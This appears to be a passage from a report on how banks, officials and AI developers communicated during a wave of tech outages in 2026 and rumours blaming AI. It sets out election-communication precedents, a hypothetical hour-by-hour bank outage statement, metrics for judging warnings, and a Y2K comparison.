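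A rumour was already circulating before that Tuesday. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day With All These Global Outages*, traces it to a scheduled test of the national emergency alert system. An anonymous cryptocurrency account predicted that the world's banking system would shut down on November 17 and that people would find $0.00 in their accounts. It urged them to hold cryptocurrency, which suggests a motive. A Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes listed an "AI takeover" among the possible causes.

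Someone also invented a statement by JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon that fed speculation about North Korean and Russian hackers. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that suspected bots wrote about 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages, according to PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media. This figure doesn't show that bots caused the alarm. For the software company Workday, suspected bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiracy posts, only slightly more than their 27 percent share of the other posts.

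The rumours may have changed what some people bought. Costco reported that customers were buying more water, generators and batteries, according to Semblen's *String of US Tech Outages Hits Airlines, Banks*. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, calls this panic buying and says it also happened in the UK. Buying batteries after a week of outages could equally be a sensible precaution.

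It's impossible to tell how much the year's AI warnings contributed. Many people also suspected hackers when the faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers in July 2024, long before Mythos.

Other false or exaggerated claims in 2026 began with true reports. In July, Canada's bank regulator warned banks about Mythos. The OECD's *Canadian Regulator Warns Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Threats and Phishing Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, includes an AI-written summary claiming that attackers had used Mythos to cost Canadian banks tens of millions of dollars. Further down, the same entry says that nobody had reported an actual attack or any harm. In October, Hale (2026) published *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. Such agents, which the banks had not approved, may log in simply because a customer gave them the password. A week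 later, Dragu's *Empty Accounts, New Money* (2026) told readers that AIs were "breaking into accounts" and asked whether the panic was a setup.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in 2026 of someone faking an AI break-in and convincing many people. The established cases of false claims involve a forged quotation, a failed prediction and careless retelling.

### What election officials did

In October 2020, Iranian operators sent American voters threatening emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and circulated a video that seemed to show someone using stolen voter data to cast ballots. At a press conference the next evening, US officials confirmed that Iran had obtained some voter registration data, named Iran as the sender and said the claim about fraudulent ballots was false. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, asked people to be sceptical of early, unverified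 claims.

Admitting the true part of the story first was sensible, because the people who got the messages could see that the senders had their details. Nobody appears to have measured whether the statement calmed the recipients.

Some of the reassurance that followed went too far. HPPR quoted the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz as saying that the hackers had obtained publicly available information. But a 2021 US indictment alleged that two Iranians had taken confidential data on more than 100,000 voters from a state website. The vote count was still safe, but the claim that the data was public turned out to be a poor reason for confidence.

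The FBI and CISA also published notices before anything had gone wrong. One explained that flooding an election website with traffic could stop people from reading it but not from voting. This is because these websites show unofficial results and aren't connected to the equipment that counts votes, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. If a bank has confirmed that its app can fail without affecting the record of customers' balances, it could publish a similar notice before any outage.

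CISA's "rumor control" page listed common false claims beside the facts. Its main advantage was that a reporter or county clerk could find an answer at any hour without waiting for a press officer. Prebunking experiments suggest that such facts can raise confidence, but they required participants to read short articles, while people had to find CISA's page themselves.

In 2024, state officials also warned voters about ordinary problems. Axios' *Get ready for the "perception" election hacks* reports that they expected some polling places to open late, some queues to be long and perhaps an area to lose power, and had plans for all of this. AI developers could do the same with little effort. If Anthropic had told the public in April that hurried patching would probably cause some outages, people would have had an innocent explanation ready in November.

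A quick denial doesn't make a fake disappear. Officials in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, soon exposed a 2024 video of someone destroying ballots as fake. In the Daily Herald's *The U.S. election system has safeguards. But human nature is a vulnerability*, former CISA official Kim Wyman praised their speed but said the problem is that "now it exists out there."

Surveys can't show whether these efforts worked, because the election result has a large effect on trust. The Pew Research Center found that 88 percent of voters thought officials had run the 2024 election well, up from 59 percent in 2020. The share rose from 21 to 93 percent among Trump's voters, whose candidate lost in 2020 and won in 2024, and fell from 94 to 84 percent among Democratic voters.

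Much of this federal system has shrunk or disappeared. In early 2025 CISA paused its election security work for a review and cut off funding for the centre through which election offices shared warnings. The FBI's task force on foreign influence no longer exists. Several states have their own web pages answering rumours, which don't depend on the federal government. Federal officials responded to the rumours of November 2026 in interviews and at hearings, but their explanations did not always match.

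### Denials and excuses

An official who denies an attack before anyone has checked takes a large risk to calm people only a few hours earlier. If the denial is wrong, people have good reason to doubt many of the official's later statements.

Senior officials worded their denials very differently in November. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told reporters with "98 percent certainty" that the outages were not a cyberattack, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. He didn't explain how he reached that number, though it sounds like a measurement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, worded his denial better. He began with "Based on what we know today" and ruled out only a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).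 Secretary of State Marco Rubio also ruled out cybercriminals.

A denial should cover one event and carry a date. Three days after its software bug, JPMorgan reported a real cyberattack on companies that provide services to it. ABC News' *JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Visa report cyberattack on third-party service providers* (2026) adds that payments were unaffected. The bank's explanation of Monday's bug could still be correct, but an official who had assured customers that day that hackers weren't troubling the bank would have had to retract that assurance on Thursday.

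Institutions can also dismiss a true report as a rumour. In March 2025, a hacker offered to sell data supposedly taken from the software company Oracle. The company replied, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." Weeks later it told customers that a hacker had entered two old servers, which it did not count as part of that service. The denial may have been accurate by Oracle's definition, but customers wanted to know whether someone had taken their data.

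The opposite excuse is to blame AI. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported on November 24 that the bank's head, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent glitches to security patching prompted by AI. He may well be right, and a named executive is a better source than an anonymous one. But protecting customers from AI is a more flattering explanation for the bank than a badly installed update, and both can be true of the same outage.

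That explanation had little evidence behind it when it first spread. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) found that the explanation came from three anonymous sources and conflicted with what the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had said. An institution that blames AI should be able to name the update, the flaw it was meant to fix and the minute the outage began. If it can't, a regulator should treat the outage as an ordinary management failure.

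### A bank outage, hour by hour

Suppose that on the Wednesday after Larkfield's announcement about Corvane, card payments fail at 9 a.m. at Ashmere, an invented bank that uses the program. At 9:20 someone posts a picture of an account balance of $0.00 and claims that Larkfield's AI has emptied the bank.

After 30 minutes, Ashmere's duty manager knows what has stopped working but not why. The manager can post this on the bank's status page:

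> Card payments and our app stopped working for many customers at 9 a.m. Our cash machines and branches are open. We don't know the cause yet. We have seen a picture of an empty account and are checking it. We will post again at 10:30, even if we have nothing new.

The evidence is the bank's own alarms and a few test withdrawals. The manager doesn't rule out an attack, because nobody has looked for one. If the picture had reached only a handful of people, it would be better to leave it out of the statement to avoid advertising it.

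A real statement from November shows how hard this is. Chase told the Associated Press that some transactions were slow "but customers still have access to their accounts and funds". *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that customers were having trouble getting into their accounts online. Chase may have meant that cards and branches worked, but a customer who got an error message would have found the statement false. Ashmere therefore lists what works and what doesn't.

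After four hours, the head of technology can give a probable cause:

> Card payments and the app have worked since 12:20. They failed two minutes after we installed an update and came back when we removed it. We compared account balances with last night's copy and found no missing money. We have found no sign of a break-in so far, but our security staff need until Friday to finish checking. The picture of an empty account shows a screen that our app doesn't have.

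Banks install updates constantly, so the timing alone would be weak evidence. The recovery after staff removed the update is much stronger evidence. An intruder could still have tampered with the update, which is why the statement includes "so far" and a date. CrowdStrike's chief executive could rule out an attack within hours in July 2024 because his engineers had already found the faulty file.

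Ashmere's regulator should confirm only that it is in contact with the bank, unless it has seen the logs itself. Larkfield can search its own records for anyone who used its model against Ashmere, but it can't rule out that someone used another company's model.

By Friday, an outside security firm has examined the logs, and the chief executive can take responsibility:

> Wednesday's outage lasted three hours and 20 minutes. We caused it by installing an update without first testing it on our backup server. The update fixed flaws that an AI model had found, but no AI attacked us. An outside firm checked our records for the past 30 days and found no break-in. It could not check one server because we had not kept that server's records. It will report on that server by the end of the month. We have refunded 4,100 double payments.

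If the firm had found an intruder instead, neither earlier statement would have been false. If the first checks at 9:30 had shown signs of a break-in, the bank should have said so, told customers what to do, and withheld only the details that would help the intruder stay.

Some evidence supports promising regular updates. Sabin reports that speculative posts nearly tripled on the second day of Microsoft's November outage, and by then nearly one post in five offered an alternative explanation. Longer outages also affect more people, so the lack of an explanation may not be the only cause of the increase.

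### What to measure

Before publishing, an announcer should decide what would count as success or harm. Otherwise, both it and its critics can later pick whichever figures suit them. Larkfield could publish a hash commitment to its measurement plan with the announcement.

| Measure | What to count | What to compare it with | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the named service | Customers who trust its security, asked the same question before and after | Customers of a similar service that the announcement didn't name | Counting justified distrust as harm |
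| Deposits or usage | Net withdrawals each day, or each hour during an outage | Similar banks on the same days | Blaming the announcement for a payday or a market fall |
| Time to patch | Days until half of users, and then 90 percent, have installed the fix | Equally serious flaws in other programs | Counting fixes released instead of fixes installed |
| Attack attempts | Attempts against decoy computers that run the software | Attempts against other flaws published that week | Adding decoys halfway through |
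| False claims in circulation | Customers who have heard the claim, and how many believe it | Rumours after an outage before the announcement | Counting posts, many of which come from bots |

Deposits should be checked more often than the other measures, because in a fast bank run a weekly total would arrive after the bank had failed. AI could make a run even faster than the one at Silicon Valley Bank, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper on Spanish banks.

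A comparison group shows what would probably have happened without the announcement. If Ashmere's deposits fall by 3 percent in a week and similar banks lose 2 percent, the estimated effect of the announcement is about one percentage point. That may be too low, because the news could have frightened the other banks' customers as well. Comparing the same week in earlier years gives a second estimate.

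The choice of period matters as much as the choice of group. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the tracking site Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to November 16, the most in a year. But over 30 days there had been only three major outages, compared with a typical five. People could therefore claim or deny a crisis by choosing which period to cite. Problem reports are also a doubtful measure of failures during a scare, since worried people probably check their accounts more often.

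The developer can sometimes create a comparison group fairly, without making anyone wait longer than they would have anyway. Suppose Larkfield's staff can call only 1,000 of 2,000 small clinics on the first day and need three days to reach the rest. They could email the warning to all 2,000 at once and draw lots for the order of the calls. If 45 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second have installed the fix when the later calls begin, the calls probably raised the installation rate by about 15 percentage points.

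### Y2K and the missing disaster

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look as if it was never needed. Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers spent years repairing them, and the US Department of Commerce put the American cost at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the Y2K problem had been a hoax.

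The sceptics could reasonably point to Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less than the United States and also avoided disaster. This suggests some of the American money went on unnecessary work. It doesn't show that the repairs were useless, because those countries relied less on computers and used imported software that others had already fixed.

Systems that nobody had repaired properly provide more direct evidence. After the date changed, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated women's ages for months and gave 154 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The fault could therefore do serious harm where it remained, though this one failure doesn't show that power grids would have collapsed.

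Before the date arrived, engineers could also set the clock on a test computer forward to 2000, watch the old program fail, install the repair and try again. Those tests are better evidence than the quiet New Year's Day because they show what each repair prevented.

An AI developer can do the same with a software flaw. Larkfield's model changed payments in 12 of 40 attempts on the old version of Corvane. The company should keep a copy of that version on an isolated computer and run the same 40 attempts on the new version. If all 40 fail, the model's true success rate with that method is probably below about 7 percent. Larkfield can publish both results once nearly every bank has installed the fix. People can then judge the warning even if no criminal ever tried the attack.
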